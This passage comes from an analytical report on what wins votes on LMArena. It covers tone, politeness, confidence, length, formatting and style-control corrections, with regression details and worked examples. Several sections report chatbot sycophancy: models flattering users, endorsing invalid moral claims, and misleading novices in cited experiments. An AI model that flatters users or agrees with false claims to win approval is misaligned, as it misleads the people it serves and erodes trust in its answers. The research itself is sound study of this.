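Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time, so voters do not simply prefer warmer answers. Arena suggests that many of these battles began with requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted a rude answer. If so, the result is evidence that voters reward compliance, but only weak evidence about tone.

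LMArena's published sample of a very negative answer is blunt but correct. A user had asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replied that this had never happened, that it was impossible and that "the question is nonsense". If the label covers many answers like this, some very negative answers may also have won because they corrected a false assumption that the other model accepted.

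The other samples also mix tone with accuracy. The negative one scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then gets a simple puzzle wrong by concluding that she has seven sisters when she has one. The very positive one combines warmth, praise and a probably wrong answer. Asked a trivia question about an actor's dog, it opens with "A very specific and delightful question!" and names James Dean, although the dog was called Kirk and its owner was more likely William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk. Three examples can't show how often each tone goes with a wrong answer, but they do show that a preference for one tone isn't necessarily a preference for being flattered or misled.

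### Politeness, informality and jokes

Arena's voters differ most clearly from other datasets' raters in how much they favor politeness. The more polite answer won 51% of decided votes on Arena, 63% in PRISM and about 71% in MultiPref. The Arena figure is not distinguishable from chance.

Politeness is hard to label. When two people independently judged whether two Arena answers differed in politeness, they agreed barely more often than chance. Unreliable labels pull any result towards 50%, so Arena's voters may care slightly more about politeness than the figure suggests. But Findeis and colleagues used the same judge on all three datasets and found clear preferences in the other two. Refusals could also affect the result if they are often polite. An answer that apologises before declining would count as the more polite one but usually lose, which could cancel out some of the votes that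 polite answers gain elsewhere.

Movva and colleagues compared the same traits across several datasets, using an LLM judge to label 10,000 pairs from each and adjusting for length. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM's participants disliked it, which was the largest effect for PRISM in this comparison. Flippant jokes raised an answer's expected win rate on Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF.

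Findeis and colleagues found that the funnier answer won 69% of decided votes on Arena but only 42% in PRISM. Humour separated the answers in just 5% of Arena's battles, and many of the users in those battles had presumably asked for something funny. Someone who asks for a limerick and picks the funnier one is choosing the answer that better fits the request. In PRISM, where abortion is a typical subject, a joke is more likely to annoy.

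The two studies differ on informality. Findeis and colleagues found that the more casual answer won 60% of decided votes, but also that the more formal one won 53%. Both results are possible because the judge applied the two labels to different sets of battles. It labeled one answer as more casual in 12% of battles and one as more formal in 46%. Formal answers may also be longer, which would help them in a study that doesn't adjust for length. Voters therefore seem to prefer casual answers in the few conversations that suit a casual tone, rather than in general.

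Voters didn't reward follow-up questions either. Answers that ended with one won 43% of decided votes. In most battles the voter sees only one reply from each model, so a question at the end may make the answer seem unfinished.

### Confidence and admitted uncertainty

Voters reward confidence more reliably than friendliness. In Findeis and colleagues' data, the two answers differed in confidence in 43% of battles, and the more confident one won about 62% of decided votes. Answers that admitted more uncertainty won about 41%, and more avoidant answers won only 17%, not much more than outright refusals.

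Voters may favour confident answers because they like a confident tone, or because those answers are often better. The more factually correct answer won about 68% of decided votes, and the judge tended to rate the more correct answer as the more confident one too.

The judge's accuracy labels aren't reliable enough to settle this. When Findeis and colleagues compared them with human annotators' labels, the two agreed on which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some answers the judge labelled more accurate may just have been written more confidently. To find out how often voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, researchers would need to use questions with known answers and vary the confidence of right and wrong answers separately.

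### Do voters want the chatbot to agree with them?

Tone is only indirect evidence of sycophancy. A direct test has to find cases where the user made a claim, judge whether the claim was true or reasonable, and see which answer won. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using votes from Arena and two other datasets.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from Arena and graded the 12,759 in which the user made at least one claim. A language model first classified each claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or impossible to verify. It then rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, with clarifying questions and neutrality in between. Three of the researchers labelled 299 examples themselves, and the model matched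 their majority view 92% of the time on whether the agreement was inappropriate.

On Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of cases, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in 51.8%. The researchers subtract the second figure from the first to get a margin of +8.6 points. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time.

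A preference of that size could move a model a little way up the leaderboard. If about a quarter of all battles contain a claim, and the answers differ in agreeability in roughly half of those, agreement can matter in about one battle in eight. A model that gave the more agreeable answer in every one of those battles, and won 59% of them, would gain about 8 points of Arena Score, which is close to the gap between first and second place in November 2026. This estimate assumes that agreement causes the wins, which the data can't establish.

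It matters more whether voters still prefer agreement when the user is wrong. The table shows the margins, in percentage points, for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
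| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

When a user states a correct fact, an accurate answer has to agree, so the first row could reflect only a preference for accuracy. On factual matters, Arena's margin shrinks by almost half when experts disagree or the evidence is mixed, which is consistent with voters mainly wanting good answers.

On moral and personal questions, by contrast, Arena's margin is larger, and it is largest when the claim is invalid. Arena voters therefore seem to want support most when, by the grader's standards, the chatbot should have challenged them. This is more worrying because Arena's overall margin rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, and across the datasets the preference for validation was stronger when users had signalled that they weren't open to disagreement.

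Bhattacharjee and colleagues still read the evidence as weak, for good reasons. Their scale measures how far an answer leans towards the user, so an answer can score higher than its rival without endorsing anything false. They also found that Arena's winning answers were only slightly more likely than its losing ones to fail to correct a claim that needed correction.

The figure for invalid moral claims may also come from a small group. The researchers report results for any group with more than 100 examples. If this one had just over 100 and around half were ties, the margin of error would be about 14 points. The true figure would still be above zero, but it might be no larger than the figure for valid facts.

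Compliance could also account for part of it. Some users who make offensive moral claims on Arena are presumably asking for a speech, story or joke to match, and a model that objects may be refusing the task as well as challenging the claim. Users may then vote for the other model because it wrote what they asked for. To separate the effect of compliance from that of agreement, researchers would need to compare only pairs in which both models did what the user asked.

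Findeis and colleagues' labels offer a rough check on whether voters reward agreement with false claims. When one answer agreed more with the user "even if factually incorrect", it won 65% of decided votes on Arena, compared with 46% in PRISM and 32% in MultiPref. The Arena figure should be treated with caution because the judge that assigned the labels is unreliable about facts. The difference between Arena and MultiPref is harder to dismiss, since the same judge labelled both. The two answers differed on this trait in only 5% of Arena's battles, compared with 30% for factual accuracy.

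### How other groups compare

For Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest margins, people in five countries chose among four answers on subjects that involve values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters pick whatever they personally like, while these annotators may judge more deliberately. The answers also differed less. A single model wrote all four, and 70% of the pairs were equally agreeable. Even when one answer was more agreeable, people chose it only 52% of the time, compared with 59% on Arena. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on who is choosing, what they asked and how the researchers told them to choose.

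Before the Arena analyses, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. All else being equal, an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, but also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The votes came from data Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant, so they don't show what Arena's visitors prefer.

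People seeking personal advice may want sympathy more than agreement. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. For example, a person can want a chatbot to acknowledge that a break-up hurts without wanting it to agree that their former partner was entirely to blame.

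### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Researchers can control how sycophantic a chatbot is in an experiment, unlike in an Arena battle. Skila AI, a technology news site, describes one such experiment with about 1,000 participants. People who received flattering, agreeable answers rated the models as more trustworthy and were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model than to the honest one. After a single conversation, they were also less willing to repair conflicts with other people and felt more justified in breaking social norms.

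That is stronger evidence than anything in Arena's votes that people like sycophancy, at least in personal conflicts. But it doesn't show that the same effect decides many Arena battles. Arena voters see two answers side by side, which may make flattery easier to notice, and most battles don't involve a quarrel in which the voter wants someone to take their side.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, cite other experiments in which sycophantic chatbots misled novices who were trying to solve problems and left people holding more extreme attitudes with more confidence. They also cite research in which truthfulness was people's most common demand of AI. Someone may want a truthful assistant and still rate a flattering one higher, because an answer that confirms a mistaken belief looks truthful to the person who holds it.

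### Are newer models more flattering?

Recent models have mostly moved toward praising users less, although developers competing for a high rank would have a reason to add praise if it won many votes. Findeis and colleagues measured how much more or less ten models complimented the user than GPT-4o did. On their strength scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.55, a very large difference. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored −0.03, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.03. OpenAI's models went from 0.20 for GPT-5-Chat to −0.10 for GPT-5.1-Chat and about zero for GPT-5.3-Chat. The four Claude models all stayed slightly below GPT-4o.

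These scores came from a Gemini model, which might have scored other Gemini models differently. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also found steep falls after Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, but it rated Gemini 3.1 Pro as somewhat more complimentary than GPT-4o, at 0.14.

Flattery may still have been winning votes when it declined. Developers had other reasons to cut it, including the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. The decline suggests that a lab may be willing to lose votes to make its chatbot much less complimentary.

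Endorsement changed less than praise. All ten models were within 0.02 of GPT-4o on agreeing with users who were wrong, according to the first judge's labels. But the researchers used ordinary prompts, few of which would have led a model to agree with a false claim, so the test could easily miss sycophancy that appears only on certain subjects.

In the report that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

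## How much do length and formatting count?

Length is the strongest and most consistent style effect in Arena's votes. When two models are equally strong, a much longer answer wins roughly 56% to 60% of decided votes. Estimates for headings, lists and bold text vary far more, from almost nothing to a 19-point change in win rate, mostly because researchers measure formatting differently.

### Adding style to the regression

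A model that writes long answers might win because people like length or because its answers are better. The usual way to separate the two comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which appeared in August 2024. The method adds four style features to the Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens (the words and word fragments that chatbots process), list items, headings and pieces of bold text. The formula becomes

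P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

As before, a and b are the models' strengths, and σ is the S-shaped curve. Each z measures how much more A's answer has of one feature than B's does, and the matching γ is that feature's weight in the vote.

Fitting the formula estimates the strengths and the weights together. The fit can separate them because each model writes more on some prompts than on others and faces both wordy and terse opponents. The regression attributes a model's wins to length if they come mainly when its answer is the longer one, and to the model's strength if it wins about as often when its answer is shorter.

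To calculate z, LMSYS starts with a relative difference:

d = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

The measure d, which is the difference in length divided by the combined length, is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the difference only in the second pair.

LMSYS then "normalises" d without giving the calculation. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the method for their own arena and standardised the differences, rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) describe Arena's calculation in the same way in *What Wins a Vote?*. A z of 1 is therefore a gap of one standard deviation. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about a third of battles have a gap at least that large in either direction.

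Suppose two models are equally strong, their answers have the same formatting, and A's answer is one standard deviation longer. LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, so

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.249)) ≈ 0.56

Arena Scores work in powers of ten, so converting the weight into points means dividing by the natural logarithm of 10:

400 × 0.249 / 2.303 ≈ 43 points

Those 43 points are more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. But a model would gain all 43 only if its answers were that much longer than its opponents' in every battle.

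### Arena's estimates from 2024

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, then with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

An answer one standard deviation ahead on lists, headings and bold text together would gain about 13 points if the regression includes length, and about 37 if it doesn't. Long answers tend to contain more formatting, so without length in the regression, the formatting weights include some of its effect. Leaving out formatting raises the weight for length only slightly, from 0.249 to 0.267. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting was secondary.

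The weights had barely changed by April 2025, when Chen and colleagues added tone and emojis to the regression. Length had a weight of 0.238, headings 0.029, lists 0.020 and bold text 0.014.

### Why does formatting look minor in one study and large in another?

Two other analyses of Arena votes suggest that formatting matters much more. Movva and colleagues found that using headings, lists and bold text changed the win rate by 19 points when answers were equally long, which means the more formatted answer won just under 60% of decided votes. Findeis and colleagues gave more structured formatting a strength of 0.17, the highest of the 40 traits they tested. Being more verbose came second at 0.16, and being more factually correct came third at 0.11.

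The dates explain little of the disagreement. Findeis and colleagues used votes from June to August 2024, just before LMSYS published its estimates. Movva and colleagues included later votes, but Chen and colleagues still found small weights for formatting in 2025.

The studies' definitions matter more. LMSYS splits formatting into three counts that often rise and fall together, so each captures only part of formatting's effect, while Movva and colleagues treat it as a single trait. LMSYS's published formula also uses relative differences, so one bold phrase against none counts the same as thirty against none. Findeis and colleagues don't adjust for length, so length probably accounts for some of their 0.17.

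LMSYS also adjusts for which models wrote the answers. The other two studies don't, so they may attribute to formatting some votes that strong models would have won anyway.

Zilinskas and colleagues measured how much such choices matter, using 137,293 decided votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature raised the odds of winning. Every column adjusts for the models. The middle column also adjusts for the other formatting features, including emojis and code blocks, and the last column adds length and several measures of language, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

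| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

An 11% rise in the odds moves a 50% chance of winning to about 53%, and a 27% rise moves it to about 56%. The apparent effect of lists almost disappears, although the voters have not changed. The adjustment for models is just as important, since without it the figure for bold text would have been 29.1% instead of 11.0%.

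These percentages can't be compared directly with Arena's weights, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference between two counts rather than the relative difference. But they suggest that much of the gap between LMSYS and the other two Arena studies comes from differences in what each adjusts for.

The choice of prompts could also contribute. Movva and colleagues left out maths and coding questions, where layout might count for less. The French votes support this only weakly. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 39% on requests for advice and 35% on summaries, but also by 28% on coding. The estimate was negative only for translation, and that result could easily be due to chance. The researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keyword, so the categories are rough.

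Huang and colleagues show that separate estimates of how much length and formatting count can be unstable. In October 2026, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model, and people compared the results at a conference and online. The agents then retrained their chatbots, and people voted again. The weight for length rose from 0.17 in the first round to 0.39 in the second, while the weight for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. These individual weights have wide margins of error because the two regressions used only about 800 and 1,100 votes. The four style weights added up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, which suggests that long, formatted answers did about equally well both times.

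### Votes from 2025 and later

The preference for length continued in the 2025 votes. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 battles in English from the combined 100k and 140k releases. They adjusted for the models, the accuracy of the answers and thirteen style features. For a user with average tastes, an answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in their data, one standard deviation longer means about three times as long.

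Formatting again had small effects once the regression included length. The weights were 0.06 for bold text and between 0.02 and 0.03 for headings and the two kinds of list, compared with 0.39 for length. A table helped a little more, giving an answer a 54% chance of beating an otherwise identical one.

However, users disagree about layout much more than the averages suggest. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table, while only 9% prefer shorter answers.

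In a blog post, Liu (2026) separately analysed the 140k release, trying to predict the winner of each battle from eleven features of the text other than its meaning. Most of these measured length, complexity or layout. The predictions scored 0.656, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Word count was the best predictor, followed by bold text and the arrangement of paragraphs. Bullet points slightly lowered the chance of winning.

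Liu then looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five points of each other. Style still predicted the winner better than guessing, with a score of 0.585, but the weight for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14. Liu concludes that layout decides close contests at the top of the leaderboard.

That conclusion is too strong, because the win rates used to match the models already include the effect of style. Suppose a wordy model and a terse one win equally often. If length attracts votes, the terse model must be better in some other way, and that advantage will offset the appeal of longer answers in battles between the two. Length would then look less important in close battles even if voters liked it just as much.

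Users of another leaderboard showed a similar preference for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally asks registered users to compare two answers. Counting ties in the total, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought.

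Even modest differences in length seem to count. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the longer answer won 72% of decided votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. These figures, like Scale AI's, are raw, so they may partly reflect better models writing longer answers.

### Do voters reward presentation over accuracy?

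Findeis and colleagues rank structure and verbosity above factual correctness, but structure ranks higher than correctness only because answers differed in it more than twice as often. When answers differed in accuracy, the more accurate one won about 68% of decided votes. When they differed in structure, the more structured one won about 62%. This suggests that a difference in accuracy affected votes more than a difference in structure, though the judge's accuracy labels are unreliable.

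Fradkin and colleagues compare accuracy and length more directly, using a language model, GLM 5.2, to score every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. With style and model held equal, an average user chose an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 about 73% of the time, but chose one scored 10 over one scored 7 only 57% of the time. That is less than the 60% of the time they chose an answer that was one standard deviation longer.

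Combined, their estimates imply that an answer scoring 6 for accuracy would have an almost even chance of beating a perfect one if it were one standard deviation longer. If the longer answer scored only 3, its chance would fall to about 29%. Voters therefore seem to reject badly wrong answers but often overlook smaller faults, or care less about them than about detail.

The scores are uncertain. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second model rescore a sample, its ratings of accuracy as low, medium or high matched the first model's about four-fifths of the time, but the ratings often differed for answers of medium accuracy. Random scoring errors would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

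### Answers with deliberate mistakes

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

This is better evidence than Arena's votes that presentation can outweigh accuracy, because the researchers chose the flaws and knew which answers contained them. But it has limited relevance to Arena because visitors there write their own prompts. That could help them spot an answer that misses the point, but people often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may not recognise a false one.

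Wu and Aji also tried rating answers on several qualities separately instead of giving each answer a single overall score. This greatly improved the evaluations by language models, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to those by crowd workers. The crowd workers may have missed many of the errors, rather than noticing them and judging them less important than style. If so, asking Arena's voters to consider accuracy separately might not help much either.

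### Experts also prefer longer answers

If people choose long answers only because they can't judge the content, experts should favour them much less. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and the language model GPT-4 Turbo each judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues calculated the strength of each trait for each group. Where the table gives two figures for a group, they come from its two sets of judgements.

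| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

All the judges saw the same pairs of answers, so differences in the strength of their preferences mostly reflect how they chose. Non-experts preferred verbose answers about a fifth more strongly than experts did, and GPT-4 Turbo's preference was slightly stronger still. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

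The experts also strongly preferred longer answers. Their preference had a strength of about 0.3, nearly double the 0.16 for Arena's voters, although the prompts and answers in the two datasets differed. Expertise seems to reduce this preference only a little, either because experts use the same shortcuts as other voters or because the longer answers were better.

### Links and sources

Citations could mislead voters in the same way as length, by making an answer look well researched. The closest measure in Fradkin and colleagues' data is whether an answer contains a link, which only 4% did. On average, a link made no clear difference to the vote, but users varied more in their taste for links than for any other style feature. A user one standard deviation keener on links than average would choose an answer with a link over an otherwise identical one without it about 81% of the time, compared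 with about 17% for a user one standard deviation less keen than average. The analysis treats each battle separately, so some of this variation may come from differences between requests rather than between people.

A vote doesn't show whether the user opened a link or whether the linked page supported the claim. Wrong answers can include sources. In Chen and colleagues' sample of a very positive tone, for example, the chatbot probably named the wrong owner of a dog but listed three sources at the end. To learn whether unsupported citations win votes, researchers would need to compare answers that differ only in whether their sources support the text. Citations also matter more for chatbots that search the web, which Arena ranks separately.

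### When longer answers are better

Voters may also be right to prefer longer answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and can improve it. Fradkin and colleagues' adjustment for accuracy doesn't show whether voters are right, because an accurate one-line answer can still leave out what the user needed.

The French votes fit the explanation that voters dislike incomplete answers but gain little from extra detail once an answer covers the question. Among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation more length raised the odds of winning by 45%, compared with only 6% among longer answers. The benefit should not fade so quickly if voters simply liked long text.

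Huang and colleagues' results point the same way. The AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained the lowest-rated chatbot in their first round, and a fifth of that chatbot's answers had fewer than 150 characters. After retraining, its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its score, adjusted for length and formatting, rose from 207 points behind the reference model to 35 behind. The adjustment should have removed the advantage of length itself, so the longer answers probably contained more of what people wanted. But the adjustment may work poorly for answers as short as the original ones.

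Formatting can also be useful, but its effects depend on the task. In the French data, putting code in a separate block raised the odds of winning by 13% on coding requests and lowered them by 6% on writing tasks. A voter who wants to copy working code has good reason to prefer it separate from the explanation.

Bold text seems to work more through first impressions. With length and language held equal, it raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3% when they had continued the conversation. The benefit of a varied vocabulary, which voters can notice only by reading, hardly changed. Most Arena votes also follow a single exchange, where the French results suggest that bold text counts most. But users choose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different needs or asked different kinds of questions.

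## Can the ranking be corrected for style, tone and refusals?

Arena can estimate how much length and formatting help each model and subtract that advantage, and its main text ranking now appears to do so by default. It has tested a similar correction for tone but doesn't seem to have adopted it, and it has no correction aimed at refusals. All these corrections are limited because a count of words or headings can't distinguish padding from a fuller explanation.

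### How style control came about

By August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten places above Claude 3 Opus. Some users' experience, however, suggested that the Claude models were better. The result had already drawn enough interest for the site's team to build a tool for browsing GPT-4o mini's battles, which LMArena dates to 26 July. A month later, LMSYS attributed part of the model's success to its style.

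Style control gives a model less credit for wins that the length and formatting of its answers predict. LMSYS took the idea from earlier work, citing *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by Dubois and colleagues (2024). AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. The judge favoured long answers, so Dubois and colleagues used a regression to estimate which answer the judge would prefer if both were the same length.

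The two methods measure length differently. Where Arena uses relative differences, AlpacaEval uses

tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

In this correction, 20 extra tokens count the same whether the other answer has 20 tokens or 500. The tanh function flattens out for large gaps, so once the length gap exceeds about two standard deviations, making the longer answer even longer hardly changes the correction.

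LMSYS published the rankings before and after its own correction. It also tested length and formatting separately.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

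GPT-4o mini fell five places and Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell twelve, while Claude 3 Opus rose six, overtaking GPT-4o mini. On the harder prompts, which Arena ranks separately, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd to a tie for 1st. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and gained only one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS's summary describes it as rising substantially.

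Length has by far the largest weight in the regression, but correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than correcting for length alone. How far a model moves depends on both the weight and how unusual the model's style is. Claude 3 Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals but wrote answers of fairly typical length. Formatting also gets more weight when the regression leaves out length, which may be why Claude 3 Opus ranked higher under the formatting-only correction than under the full one.

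These results fit the users' suspicion that GPT-4o mini ranked high partly because of how it presented its answers, but they don't prove that the corrected ranking is right. Any adjustment that penalised long, formatted answers would have lowered the models that write them, even if voters had good reasons for liking those answers.

### From an optional view to the default

At first, visitors had to select the style-controlled ranking. About two months after the launch, a host told two of Arena's leaders on *In the Arena*, from the podcast Latent Space, that he had expected it to become the default. One replied that they were still considering it, but that "once you take that step, you're introducing your opinion". Some people want to know which model would win if the answers were equally long, while others don't care, and the team didn't want to decide for them.

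Arena later made style control the default, probably in the first half of 2025 or soon after. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a third-party copy of the ranking from 12 June, still listed models by their uncorrected rank, with the style-controlled rank beside it. On 26 August, Arena announced that its ranking of chatbots with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style affected votes differently there. That exception makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena has logged all changes to its method since July 2025. The switch isn't in the log, so it probably happened before the first entry on 14 July.

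The correction still seems to use the features chosen in 2024. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, the style-control data released with the 140k votes in July 2025 consisted of token and formatting counts. No new style features appear in the log up to late October 2026. In May 2026, Arena added terms for the two biases in its converted chats, but neither concerns style.

Cherry AI's copy shows roughly how much the correction mattered in 2025. Before it, four models shared third place, with eight points between them. Afterwards, the two from OpenAI were second and fourth, Google's was sixth and xAI's was eighth. The first two places didn't change. When models are this close, a modest difference in style can separate them by several places.

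Arena now publishes both versions of its text, vision, search and document rankings, so anyone can make the same comparison for newer models, though its announcement of the data doesn't include one. The effect could still be large. At the 2024 weight, a model whose answers were typically half a standard deviation longer than its opponents' would lose about 22 points to the correction, well over half the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. That estimate is probably still usable, because LMArena found the weights "fairly stable" over time in its 2025 analysis.

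The November scores are presumably style-controlled, so a developer who only makes a model wordier should gain little in the main ranking. Voters would still favour the longer answers, but the regression would attribute most of the extra wins to length.

A single set of weights also fits some users and tasks better than others. Arena's decision about its search ranking shows that the effects of style vary with the kind of request. They vary between people too, as Fradkin and colleagues found with tables. A correction that assumes everyone slightly prefers formatting adjusts scores in the wrong direction for users who prefer plain answers.

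### Correcting for tone

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues corrected the ranking for emojis and tone, a method they called "sentiment control." Arena reported that xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the corrected ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose noticeably.

Tone may explain only a small part of those moves, because the comparison also corrected for length and formatting, and tone had far less weight than length. A cheerful model that also writes long, heavily formatted answers would fall a long way under ordinary style control alone. Measuring what sentiment control adds would require comparing its ranking with one corrected only for length and formatting.

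Arena said in that post that it would soon add sentiment control to every leaderboard category. It doesn't appear to have done so, at least not for long. The data supplied for style control three months later contained no tone labels, sentiment control never appears in the log, and the public history has only two versions of each ranking, one with style control and one without. In its 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena cites both style and sentiment control as examples of its research.

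Arena hasn't given a reason, but tone is harder to correct for than length. A program can count tokens exactly, but a language model has to classify an answer as "positive" or "very positive", and its mistakes would affect every model's score. The original labels came from one of Google's Gemini models, so a Google model would have influenced its competitors' scores. It's also less obvious that the effect of tone should be removed. Someone who asks for comfort after a bereavement reasonably expects warmth, so it is part of a good answer.

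### When longer answers are better answers

LMSYS acknowledged from the start that style control can't establish what causes people to vote as they do. A simple calculation shows how much this limitation can matter.

Suppose a user asks what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought it down to £40. Model A's answer states that £40 is 80% of the original price, divides 40 by 0.8 to get £50, and checks that 20% of £50 is £10. Model B's answer is just "£50". Both are correct, but A's answer lets the user follow and check the calculation.

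Suppose also that A wins 60% of the decided votes on questions like this one, entirely because people value the explanation. That is a lead of about 70 points. If A's answers are one standard deviation longer than B's, and the regression uses the length weight that LMSYS estimated in 2024, it attributes 43 of those points to length. The correction therefore removes more than half of a lead that A earned, leaving 27 points, or about 54% of decided votes.

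Now suppose A replaces the explanation with a restatement of the question, praise for the user's interest in percentages and an offer of further help, using the same number of tokens. The regression again subtracts 43 points. This time the correction may be justified, but the regression treats both versions of A's answer alike because it uses only their token counts.

More votes wouldn't solve this. If longer answers win because they contain more explanation, the weight for length will still include the value of that explanation. Statisticians would call explanation a confounder here because it affects both an answer's length and its chance of winning, so part of the effect attributed to length is due to explanation.

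Comparing models "at equal length" is ambiguous because an answer can be shortened in different ways. Someone could delete the check at the end of A's first answer, delete the whole explanation or tighten the wording, and each edit would produce an answer of a different quality. Style control estimates an average over the long and short answers that happened to appear on Arena, and that average may not match any of these edits.

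A correction for length can also remove too little. If voters reward a trait that isn't in the regression, models that show it more than others will still score higher for it. Confidence is probably one such trait, because voters tend to favour it and none of the four style features measures it. A model that always sounds sure of itself would therefore keep most of the benefit.

LMArena found another influence of this kind in the 2025 data. After a vote, users can continue the conversation with two new models, which receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Counting them lowered the style-controlled scores of every Gemini model and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model. The scores therefore partly reflected which model had written the previous answer,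 an influence separate from headings and length.

Style control is still useful despite these problems, because it shows how much of a model's lead is associated with long, formatted answers, even if some of that lead was deserved. It is best to compare the rankings with and without it. A model that ranks high on both probably doesn't owe its position to length or formatting. If a model drops sharply under style control, the content of its longer answers needs a closer look.

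### Would an experiment settle it?

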